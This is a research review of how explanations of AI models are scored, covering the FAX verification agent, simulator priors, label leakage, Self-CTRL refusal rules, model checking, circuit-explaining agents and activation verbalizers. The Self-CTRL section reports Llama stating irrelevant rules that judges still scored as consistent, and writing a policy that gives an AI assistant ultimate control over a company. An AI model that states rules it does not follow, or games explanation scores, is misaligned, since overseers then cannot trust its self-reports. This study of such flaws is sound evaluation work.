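Verification can do harm when applied to a new kind of problem. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, a checking method developed on mathematics lowered accuracy on commonsense questions and more often turned right answers into wrong ones.

No people read the Crafter explanations in the evaluation. An LLM may gain much more from an explanation than a person does, as in the experiment with GPT-4's self-explanations, so the benefit to users could be far smaller than 0.22. A study could show people the draft and the FAX version and ask them to predict the policy's next action after several edits. It could also record how confident they were, because Kim and colleagues worry that users will take the word "verified" as a guarantee and check the model's decisions less carefully.

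### Follow-ups since May 2026

No independent replication of FAX seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Related systems published since May mostly check explanations against something other than new runs of the target model. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) turns the log of an AI agent's actions into an explanation and flags claims that the log doesn't support. Unlike the FAX study, it included human evaluators, but a log shows only what the agent did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. *SimXAI* (2026), a conversational system, checks 71 answers against the output of its explanation tools but doesn't assess whether the tools themselves are faithful to the model.

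Kim and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026 and have released the code, the three trained policies, and every explanation and score. Other researchers can rescore the explanations with a different LLM, or count how often the policies repeated their original action, without generating anything new. The random-edit control would take more work, but the saved drafts and policies are enough to run it.

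## When is a high prediction score misleading?

A simulator may predict a model's output correctly because an explanation informed it, or because it would have guessed right anyway. Guessing is much easier for models that predict diabetes or credit risk than for Crafter's policies. When Kim and colleagues tested explanations of the easier kind of model, an LLM without explanation tools scored highest.

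### A good score without evidence

These tests used three classifiers that Slack and colleagues released with TalkToModel. The classifiers predict diabetes, credit risk (from the German Credit data) and whether a defendant will reoffend (from the COMPAS data). For each one, Qwen3-8B answered 12 questions about important features, counterfactuals, the effects of changes and the classifier's general behaviour.

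Qwen3-8B was also the evaluator and, as in Crafter, wrote five edits per explanation. Each classifier has only two possible decisions, so a prediction was instead scored as correct if the edit moved the model's probability in the direction the explanation implied. An edit that moved it by less than 0.01 earned half credit. A random explanation would score about 0.5.

The LLM without tools averaged 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.65 for TalkToModel, even though its prompt left out the dataset description that FAX received. It didn't need much help, because most people could guess that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes and that previous crimes raise the predicted risk of reoffending. The evaluator was the same LLM, so it could guess this too.

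To see how much these guesses mattered, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, the number of previous crimes and the loan amount) and trained a new classifier on the remaining features. An LLM that relies on general knowledge will probably still name the removed features, although the new classifiers can't use them.

| Method and classifier | Diabetes | COMPAS | German Credit | Average |
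|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without tools, original | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LLM without tools, retrained | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| FAX, original | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| FAX, retrained | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

It is unclear how far the score fell for the LLM without tools, because the November version of the paper still contains conflicting figures. The text gives an average of 0.68 after retraining, with 0.54 on COMPAS, while the tables give 0.60, with 0.44 on COMPAS. Neither average matches the individual scores, since the three in the table average 0.63, or 0.66 with the text's COMPAS score.

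Most of the fall comes from COMPAS, whichever of these figures is used. The score on diabetes rose, perhaps because the new classifier relied more on body mass index or age, which an LLM would also predict to be important. Removing one familiar feature can leave a classifier that still relies on other familiar ones. A harder test would use a classifier that does the opposite of what the LLM would predict, such as one that counts a long credit history against the applicant.

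FAX's steady average suggests that FAX depends less on the prior, but the evidence is modest. The draft-only agent scored 0.67 on the retrained classifiers, so FAX led by 0.04 on 36 questions. The average also didn't change for TalkToModel, which writes its answers with templates instead of an LLM.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied the simulator's prior more directly. They explained text classifiers for six datasets, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies sorted by occupation. In the full version of their test, the simulator sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and some explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts without explanations.

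The texts were chosen so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5.

In one version, the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the classes. It had no examples, predictions or explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Suppose that it matched a share *c* of the classifier's correct answers and a share *e* of its errors. Since each group makes up half of the texts,

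score = (*c* + *e*) / 2

and so *e* = 2 × score − *c*. With a score of 0.7 and the highest possible *c*, which is 1, *e* is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The simulator must have matched at least 40% of the errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct answers, it must have matched half of the errors.

The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it must have matched those errors by making the same ones. For example, a surgeon's biography that dwells on patient care could easily lead both an LLM and a small classifier to answer "physician". Agreement on hard cases can therefore look like insight into a model when the two systems just make the same mistakes.

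IMDB film reviews gave the opposite result. The simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Without examples, every simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time. Whatever the prompt contained, each simulator's agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53%, close to the 50% it would get by always giving the true label.

Poché and colleagues found that explanations changed prediction scores little. They tested attributions, free-text rationales and concept explanations, which describe a classifier's internal features with typical words. Concept explanations raised scores by only about one to three percentage points with three of the four simulators. Rationales gave no reliable gain, and attributions gave a significant gain with only one simulator. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without them.

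Explanation quality also seemed to have little effect on the prediction score. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class by the absence of words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The second description is obviously better, but both methods averaged 0.712 on that set.

These results could mean that the simulators ignored useful information, or that the explanations contained little the simulators didn't already know. Poché and colleagues favour the idea that simulators take a shortcut by solving the task directly, but don't claim to have shown that the simulators never use the explanations. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the shortcut account. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even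 when the simulator disagreed with it generally lowered the scores.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so a stronger LLM might make better use of the same explanations. The tasks were also familiar, and the simulators had probably seen them in training.

### When the explanation gives away the labels

One way to block the shortcut is to hide the class names. The simulator then has to predict "Class_0" or "Class_1", and it can't use its knowledge of surgeons until it works out which label means "surgeon". *ConSim*, the earlier protocol that Poché and colleagues were replicating, hides the names this way.

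An explanation can still reveal the hidden class names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately empty explanation that uses the class's own name as the concept, such as "The classifier predicted Class_0 because of the concept 'surgeon'." This gives no information about the classifier, but it reveals what Class_0 means, so the simulator can go back to solving the task itself.

When the class names were hidden, this explanation scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real concept method. With the names visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. Hiding the names in the explanations too wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "operating theatre" would identify the class almost as well as "surgeon".

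Suppose a researcher renames a credit classifier's features F1 to F20 and its decisions A and B, so that simulators can't use what they know about lending. An explanation that says "F3 is the length of the credit history, and B means rejection" would improve predictions a great deal without describing how the classifier uses F3.

Leakage can also affect how an explainer learns. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains an LLM to explain the decisions of game-playing policies and other LLMs. During training, the explainer sees the situation but not the decision, so it can't succeed by rewording the decision. An explanation agent usually needs to know the decision it is explaining, so it's safer to guard against this leakage in the scoring.

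Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for studies that use LLM simulators:

- Include many cases that the model gets wrong, because these say more about that particular model.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
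- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

A Crafter policy's errors can't be identified by comparing its actions with correct answers, because there are none. Researchers could still apply the first recommendation by choosing states where the policy's action differs from what a simulator predicts without an explanation. A good prior would then help the simulator less, and an informative explanation would be easier to recognise.

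### Tests written from the explanation

The Crafter evaluator writes its tests after reading the explanation, so an agent can get easier tests by claiming less.

In an invented example, a policy sleeps whenever its energy is 3 or lower, and at night it also sleeps if its energy is 6 or lower. If a zombie comes close, it attacks if it has a sword and otherwise moves away. In the state the user asks about, it is daytime, energy is 2, there are no zombies, and the policy sleeps. One agent writes, "The model sleeps when its energy is 3 or lower and no zombies are near," while another describes the whole policy.

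| Test of the narrow explanation | Correct? | Test of the broad explanation | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 0: sleeps | Yes | Energy 1: sleeps | Yes |
| Energy 1: sleeps | Yes | Night, energy 6: sleeps | Yes |
| Energy 3: sleeps | Yes | Zombie near, has a sword: attacks | Yes |
| Food at maximum: sleeps | Yes | Zombie on the left, no sword: moves right | No, moves up |
| Night: sleeps | Yes | Day, energy 9: collects wood | No, moves left |

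The narrow explanation scores 1.0 and the broad one 0.6, even though the broad one is entirely true and gives much more information about the policy. It scores lower because it leads the evaluator to predict exact actions in harder situations.

The result could easily reverse on ten states from ordinary play. If two of the ten involved low energy, the narrow explanation might lead to three correct predictions, one by luck, and the broad explanation to six.

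Kim and colleagues' informativeness score was meant to detect explanations that contain too little information, but it is biased toward general statements. The grader is instructed to rate "The agent's next plan is mining stone" as more informative than the same sentence with the stone's location, because the version without the location applies to more states. However, the location would often help someone predict which way the policy will move.

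### Do state edits favour a method that uses them?

FAX checks claims by editing the state and running the policy. The evaluator then scores the explanation in the same way, using the same starting state and policy. The two prompts are also similar, since both ask for a change to named features and the behaviour that should follow if the claim is true.

This overlap gives FAX at least one advantage that has little to do with understanding the policy. Suppose its final answer says, "When the iron was removed, the model still made the pickaxe." The evaluator can turn that sentence into a test by removing the iron and predicting that the policy makes the pickaxe. The prediction must be correct, because FAX has already seen the result and the policy does the same thing every time.

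A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the comparison of three endings for the same drafts, the unrevised drafts scored 0.18 and FAX scored 0.40. Assume that a share *k* of FAX's tests repeat an edit whose result it reported, and that its other tests succeed only as often as the draft's. Then

0.40 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.18

which gives *k* ≈ 0.27, or about 1.3 of the five tests. If the evaluator copied that many edits, FAX's whole gain could come from repeating observations. Nobody has published a count, so the true share could be much lower.

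Kim and colleagues recognized the problem in their tabular experiments, where a test that copies an edit stated in the explanation counts for only 0.3 of a normal test because it doesn't check how the evaluator reads the explanation's claims. If two of five tests are copied and correct, and the other three are wrong, the unweighted score is 2/5 = 0.40. Assuming the score is a weighted average, the lower weight reduces it to 0.6/3.6, or about 0.17. They don't describe such a rule for Crafter.

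FAX showed no gain over its drafts on the original tabular classifiers, where the rule applied. Copying could explain the gain in Crafter, but the experiments also differed in the LLM, the number of possible actions and how well the prior matched the models, and these differences could explain it too.

The scoring may also favour FAX's explanations because they are built from state edits, so they tend to mention features that the evaluator can edit. For example, "It makes another pickaxe even when it has one" is easy to test by editing the state. "It is heading for the cave to look for coal" might be just as true, but it can hardly be tested with one edit and one action.

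Some of this advantage is fair, because an explanation that accurately reports what the policy did after an edit contains real information, which may be what a user wanted. But a list of observed results is less useful than an explanation that also works in new situations. A fairer test would exclude every edit that an agent had already run and use different starting states, perhaps from later in the same game.

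### Rules that are hard to contradict

An experiment with self-explanations shows how test design can affect a score. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B so that its stated rules about refusing requests would agree with its responses. They rewarded it for rules that fit its responses in explanation training, and for responses that fit its rules in behaviour training.

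For one evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to that rule. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after explanation training. Part of the increase may come from easier requests. For example, one rule stated after training prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and the resulting test asked how to engineer a contagious virus. Most safety-trained models would refuse that request regardless of the rule they had stated.

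Gemini also wrote a fixed set of 400 borderline requests, 40 for each of ten broad categories, without basing them on the rules. It then predicted Llama's responses with and without each rule. Explanation training raised the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) on these requests from −0.09 to 0.81, so the new rules contained much more useful information.

Pres and colleagues found it hard to prevent rules that were consistent but useless. In early attempts, Llama often drifted towards a principle such as "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any response is consistent with that principle, depending on what one considers safe. The researchers therefore required specific criteria for refusal and used eight LLM judges with different moral outlooks, since a vague rule should divide the judges more than a precise one.

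Some rules still scored well even though they were irrelevant to the request. After explanation training, Llama said that when a request concerned AI identity or human control over AI, it would not provide instructions for credit card hacking or descriptions of suicide methods. A user then asked for a policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's priorities, and Llama wrote it. The judges gave this pair a perfect consistency score of 1.00, although they had instructions to reject irrelevant rules. The rule didn't conflict with the response, but it didn't describe how Llama handles requests about control over AI.

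A vague explanation can also score well because of the inputs chosen for the test. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with most of the requests even before training. The data therefore contained few refusals to predict, and a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. Similarly, if a credit classifier approves 95% of applicants, "It approves most people" predicts almost all its decisions but doesn't help an applicant who wants to know about the other 5%.

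### When the model becomes easier to predict

NSG subtracts what the simulator could predict without the explanation, which removes much of the benefit of a good prior. But this also makes the score depend on how predictable the model is. Pres and colleagues found in June 2026 that behaviour training made Llama easier to predict without its rules, which lowered the measured gain.

The last column of the table is calculated from the other two using the formula for NSG, assuming that both come from the same predictions. Its values aren't reported directly.

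| Training | Accuracy without the rule | NSG | Implied accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −0.09 | 71% |
| Explanation training | 73.2% | 0.81 | 95% |
| Behaviour training | 78.5% | −0.29 | 72% |

After Llama's behaviour training, Gemini predicted Llama's behaviour about as accurately with the rule as before, perhaps slightly more so. NSG still fell sharply, mainly because Gemini's accuracy without the rule had risen by 5.5 percentage points. Pres and colleagues suggest that training Llama to follow vague rules pushed it towards generic good behaviour, which a third party can predict without seeing the rules.

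This explanation is incomplete, because a score of −0.29 means the rule made Gemini's predictions worse. Pres and colleagues add that Llama may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

A difference in baseline accuracy would also complicate a comparison between two target models. Suppose a simulator with an explanation predicts an old credit classifier and its replacement equally well, at 92%. If it could predict 60% of the old classifier's decisions without an explanation, NSG is (0.92 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.8. If the replacement follows a simpler rule and the simulator could predict 90% of its decisions without an explanation, NSG is (0.92 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.2. A reader who saw only the NSG might think the explanations had become much worse, so studies should also report accuracy with and without an explanation.

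This problem doesn't arise when researchers compare two agents on the same target model with the same tests and simulator, because both agents then have the same baseline.

### Questions with exact answers

Some explanations can be scored without a simulator. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained Llama to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins with different biases, then asked it to state each coin's probability of heads. If Llama produces *h* heads and *t* tails and states a probability *p*, its score is

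[*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*)

The score is highest when *p* equals the actual share of heads. For 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 gives a score of −0.61, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.9 gives −0.76. Llama can't raise its score with a vague or plausible answer, but very few explanations reduce to one number.

Gross and Spieker found a way to grade a wider range of statements. In August 2026, they used a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a complete description of an environment and calculates exact probabilities from it. The description lists every state, the actions available there, and the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. From this the program calculates:

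- *V*(*s*), the highest achievable probability of eventually reaching the goal from state *s*
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the same probability if the player first takes action *a* and then plays as well as possible
- *D*(*s*), the danger, meaning the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state

Before the player reaches the goal, the first two are related by

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *V*(*s′*)

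*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A state is a dead end if *V*(*s*) = 0. It is a bottleneck if every successful route passes through it, which the program checks by trapping the player there and seeing whether the goal becomes unreachable from the start.

Suppose a player on slippery ice can move right or up. Moving right reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a hole. Moving up always leads to a square from which the best play reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Then *Q* is 0.8 for right and 0.9 for up, so *V* is 0.9 and up is the best action. If the player could also stand safely on the upper square forever, *D* would be 0, because *D* describes the most cautious play rather than the best attempt to reach the goal.

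Suppose a policy moves right and an LLM explains that this was the best route to the goal, but the model checker shows that it was not. A prediction score might not reveal this error. In Zhang and colleagues' game, for example, hallucinations were unrelated to how well the LLM predicted the next action.

### How well LLMs know the environment

Gross and Spieker asked three LLMs up to ten types of question about seven environments, including an icy grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a stock market and a dam. The questions included which action was best or worst, how all the actions ranked, which of two states was safer, and whether a group of states contained a dead end. A program selected cases that looked difficult, such as pairs of states with almost equal chances of success. The table below gives the scores on those cases in the first column and on randomly selected cases in the second.

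| | Difficult cases | Random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 71% |
| Random answers | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% | 55% |

The two larger LLMs clearly encoded some information about these environments. Their overall scores were nearly the same on difficult and random cases.

Gemma 3 1B scored below random answers on the difficult cases, but this is weak evidence for Gross and Spieker's interpretation that it tends to commit to wrong answers. Most of its drop from 55% to 43% comes from two types of question, which ask whether one state is safer or more promising than another. In four of the environments, it scored 100% on random cases and 0% on difficult ones for one or both types. Random answers also scored exactly 0% or 100% on these questions in those environments, so each of these scores probably rests on very few cases. It is safer to conclude that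 a model this small does no better than guessing.

Across all the answers, including the random ones, the lowest average was 59%, for spotting dead ends in a group of states. The average for naming the worst action was 60%. Explanations often depend on such facts, as in "it didn't go left because it would have been trapped."

### Why knowing the environment isn't enough

Gross and Spieker argue that any explanation of a policy consists of claims about the environment, such as "this action is poor" or "this state is unsafe". An LLM that gets these facts wrong can't write a well-founded explanation, so passing their tests is necessary for faithfulness.

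This argument is convincing for explanations that mention goals, risks or mistakes, but it goes too far for purely behavioural ones. An agent could run a policy on edited states and correctly report that the policy flees whenever its health is below 5, without knowing whether fleeing is wise.

An LLM can pass the tests and still explain a policy wrongly, because the questions concern the best possible behaviour and the policy may behave differently. An LLM could give the correct *V* and *Q* every time for reaching a diamond in Crafter and still misinterpret Item Hoarder, which has learned to collect things. It might even be more likely to explain Item Hoarder's actions as sensible steps towards a diamond. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it interpreted a medic's exploration as an attempt to rescue people.

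The model checker could also evaluate the policy itself. Once the policy's action in each state is fixed, the environment becomes a chain of states with known probabilities, and the model checker can calculate what the policy will achieve. Gross and Spieker say their method would suit questions about a specific policy, although they tested only questions about optimal behaviour. On the icy grid, the model checker could find that the policy reaches the goal 80% of the time when 90% is possible. It could also show that the policy doesn't take the safest route, because the policy's probability of falling into a hole is higher than *D*.

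This would give exact answers about many claims that editing the state can only partly test, such as "it usually mines iron after making a pickaxe". But the program needs a complete model of the environment that is small enough to analyse, and such a model would be hard to build for Crafter's random worlds. The program would also calculate only what the policy does and how often. Two policies that choose the same action in every state would get identical results, even if one network responded to the iron and the other to something that always appeared beside it.

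## Do these checks work for explanations of a model's internals?

The lender that rejected Alice for being a woman never checked her credit, but no one could discover this by editing applications. They would need evidence about the steps the lender took to reach its decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for this kind of evidence in neural networks by studying what the networks' parts do.

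Most of this research concerns LLMs. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads update the activations by copying information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update them by processing each position separately. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that together perform a task.

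### Editing a step inside the model

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give an LLM agent a tool for activation patching, the internal counterpart of a state edit. The agent runs the network on two prompts, then repeats the first run with one component's output replaced by that component's output from the second run. The network recalculates everything after that component, and the agent sees how the final answer changes.

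A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the answer becomes "John". To find out whether an attention head contributes to this choice, one can patch its output from the second sentence into the first and calculate

effect of the head = P(Mary) in the original run − P(Mary) after patching

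If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.70 to 0.25 (invented numbers), the effect is 0.45, and the head clearly carried information that mattered.

Like a state edit, a patch shows what the network did under stated conditions. It can also hold an internal step at a chosen value, which Alice's case requires.

### Why a role is hard to refute

One run can settle the claim that a policy flees when its health is 9. But the claim that an attention head "copies the name of the person who receives something" describes a role, so it covers countless sentences and doesn't specify which result would contradict it.

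A patch that has no effect is weak evidence against such a claim, because another component may have the same effect as the patched one. If two heads each copy "Mary", patching either one alone may leave the answer unchanged. The policy with two sufficient reasons to flee raises the same problem, but it is worse inside a network because nobody has a list of the possible backups.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the same difficulty for probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a user's gender, from a model's activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. A method called amnesic probing tests this by deleting the information. If *h* is the activation and *w* is the direction the probe reads, the edited activation is

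*h̃* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

For example, deleting the direction *w* = (1, 0) from *h* = (3, 4) leaves *h̃* = (0, 4). If the model's performance drops, it was probably using the deleted information, provided that the edit removed nothing else. If performance stays the same, the model may have had a second copy of that information. An agent that followed FAX's approach and treated every unchanged output as a refutation would therefore reject many true claims about components.

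A large effect from patching a head doesn't establish the head's role. Patching a head that carries the name "Mary" could produce the same change as patching one that carries the position of the first name in the sentence. Telling them apart requires testing new sentences in which the two roles would produce different results.

Even very thorough studies can produce an incomplete explanation. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of operations such as addition. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024, another team argued that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete.

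### Early explanations of neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced the first widely used system for automating such explanations. An LLM read texts that strongly activated a neuron and guessed what the neuron responded to. A second LLM used the guess to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. This procedure involved no interventions. Later systems applied it to features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network extracts.

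Simulation scoring can also be applied to a component, such as a neuron, instead of a whole model. It can refute a bad description of when a neuron is active, but it can't show how the neuron affects the model's answer. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature can have a clear, sensible description and still play no part in later computation.

### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay and colleagues built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 that does intervene. They gave it circuits whose components human researchers had identified and described in published work, and it had to work out what each component did.

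| Task | Network | Components | Groups in the published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Who receives the object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Which year comes later | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads and 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| What is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

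The agent could patch activations, see which tokens a head attended to, and use the logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into the words it would predict. In each round it interpreted the latest results, stated three to five hypotheses, and chose its next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component analysis. Claude then grouped the components by function.

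For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed set of results for each component and asked it to describe the component in a single pass. The results came from ten of the task's prompts, and the patches used randomly chosen second prompts. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones.

The agent did about as well as the single pass, and both often, but not consistently, agreed with the human researchers. The comparison resembles the random-edit control that FAX still lacks. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no clear benefit, whereas testing hypotheses helped two of the four LLMs that Khan and colleagues used in HYVE.

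The scoring may have been too coarse to detect a benefit. GPT-5 had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from, so even a vague answer had a fair chance of matching the right one. Good experiments also didn't raise the score. In one case, the agent replaced the verb with "talked to" to test whether a head responded only to giving. The single pass couldn't test its description on new sentences like this, but a description that passed such a test scored no higher.

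### When the answer key is wrong or already known

Some of the agent's disagreements with the published explanations may not have been mistakes. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. In the box task, several heads also behaved differently from their published descriptions. An agent loses points for correctly reporting such differences.

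Agreement can also be misleading, because the model may already know the published result. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the GPT-2 circuit for choosing the recipient, and it listed individual heads and their roles without any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader of a typical explanation would have had no sign that Claude knew the circuit. For the box task, Claude didn't say that it knew the published result, but it could guess a similar algorithm.

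To see how much Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results for the GPT-2 circuit:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α runs from 0, where the evidence is intact, to 1, where it is fully shuffled. Accuracy barely changed at the lower noise levels but fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had only been reciting the published answer, shuffling the evidence should not have lowered accuracy.

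The stable scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right token and 0.05 to another, and shuffling swaps the two values. At α = 0.7, the right token gets 0.275 and the wrong one 0.575. Claude could recover the true pattern by comparing many prompts if the false peak moved around, or it could rely on its memory of the paper. The test shows that the evidence affected Claude's answers, but it does not show that Claude could have reached them without having seen the paper. Networks with planted functions, such as those used to test HYVE, avoid this problem.

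### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely affect the model. The check swaps the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately those that determine what information it passes on. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they pass on)

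Each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The table shows the average scores for five of the six tasks.

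| Task | Random groups | Researchers' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems found groups that were better than random but usually less coherent than the researchers'. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was the Pythia circuit, which includes the questionable previous-token head.

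The swap test is based on the model's own behaviour, so memorised terminology can't directly improve the score. But it tests only which heads belong together, so an agent could group the right heads and describe their function wrongly without lowering its score. The descriptions would still need separate tests. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Putting activations into words

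Researchers can train LLMs called activation verbalizers to read activations and describe them, instead of inferring a component's role from many experiments. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers meant to answer any question about another model's activations.

The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the system adds an activation *v* from the target model to the oracle's own activation *h*:

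*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* without changing its direction. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the tokens before or after the activations.

Another test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in only 21% of cases, but the best earlier method that examined the model's internals did so in 4%. The word never appears in the prompt, so this is good evidence that activations can reveal something the text doesn't.

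An oracle is not a faithful explanation tool in Kim and colleagues' sense, because an LLM composes its answers. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, these answers are often too vague to disprove, and oracles confidently invent details when pushed to be specific.

### Information from the model or from the verbalizer?

A verbalizer can also answer correctly without learning anything about the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues first reported this in September 2025. For example, if the input mentions the United States and the question is about its currency, the verbalizer only has to recover the country's name from the activations and can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

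In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two verbalizers with an LLM that saw only the input text and the question. The questions covered six subjects, including currencies, athletes and foods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbalizer | 38% | 27% |
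| Input text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage. In another test, one model reconstructed the input from the activations, and a second model answered the questions from that reconstruction. On most subjects, this method did about as well as the trained verbalizer. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activations beyond the input.

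Li and colleagues next taught target models facts about invented people, which the verbalizers had never seen. When a person's details fitted stereotypes about their name, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the details were shuffled among the people, and to zero when the names and details were entirely fictional, even though the target models had learned these facts.

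The reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the fictional facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a model that had never learned them, is more worrying. The verbalizer still gave the fictional answers, with 45% accuracy for favourite foods and 12% for countries. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest scores may be little better than guessing, but 45% is hard to explain by guessing. A user would have attributed to the target model knowledge that only the verbalizer had. Scores that depend on a simulator's prior have the same flaw, but here the prior enters when the explanation is written rather than when it is scored.

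These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and verbalizers that predate the activation oracles. The secret-word results show that explanations do contain some information about a model's internals. But Barez and colleagues still describe shortcuts such as reconstructing the input as severe and common in existing verbalizers.

### Five ways to estimate confidence

Verbalizers would be safer to use if their wrong answers had low confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five confidence estimates on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per method for each of four oracles. An oracle guessing among the 20 possible words without activations would be right 5% of the time. The four oracles, answering in free text, were right about 22% to 43% of the time.

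The table shows the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Separation is the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
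| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability the oracle gives to its answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" confidence | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number the oracle writes | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

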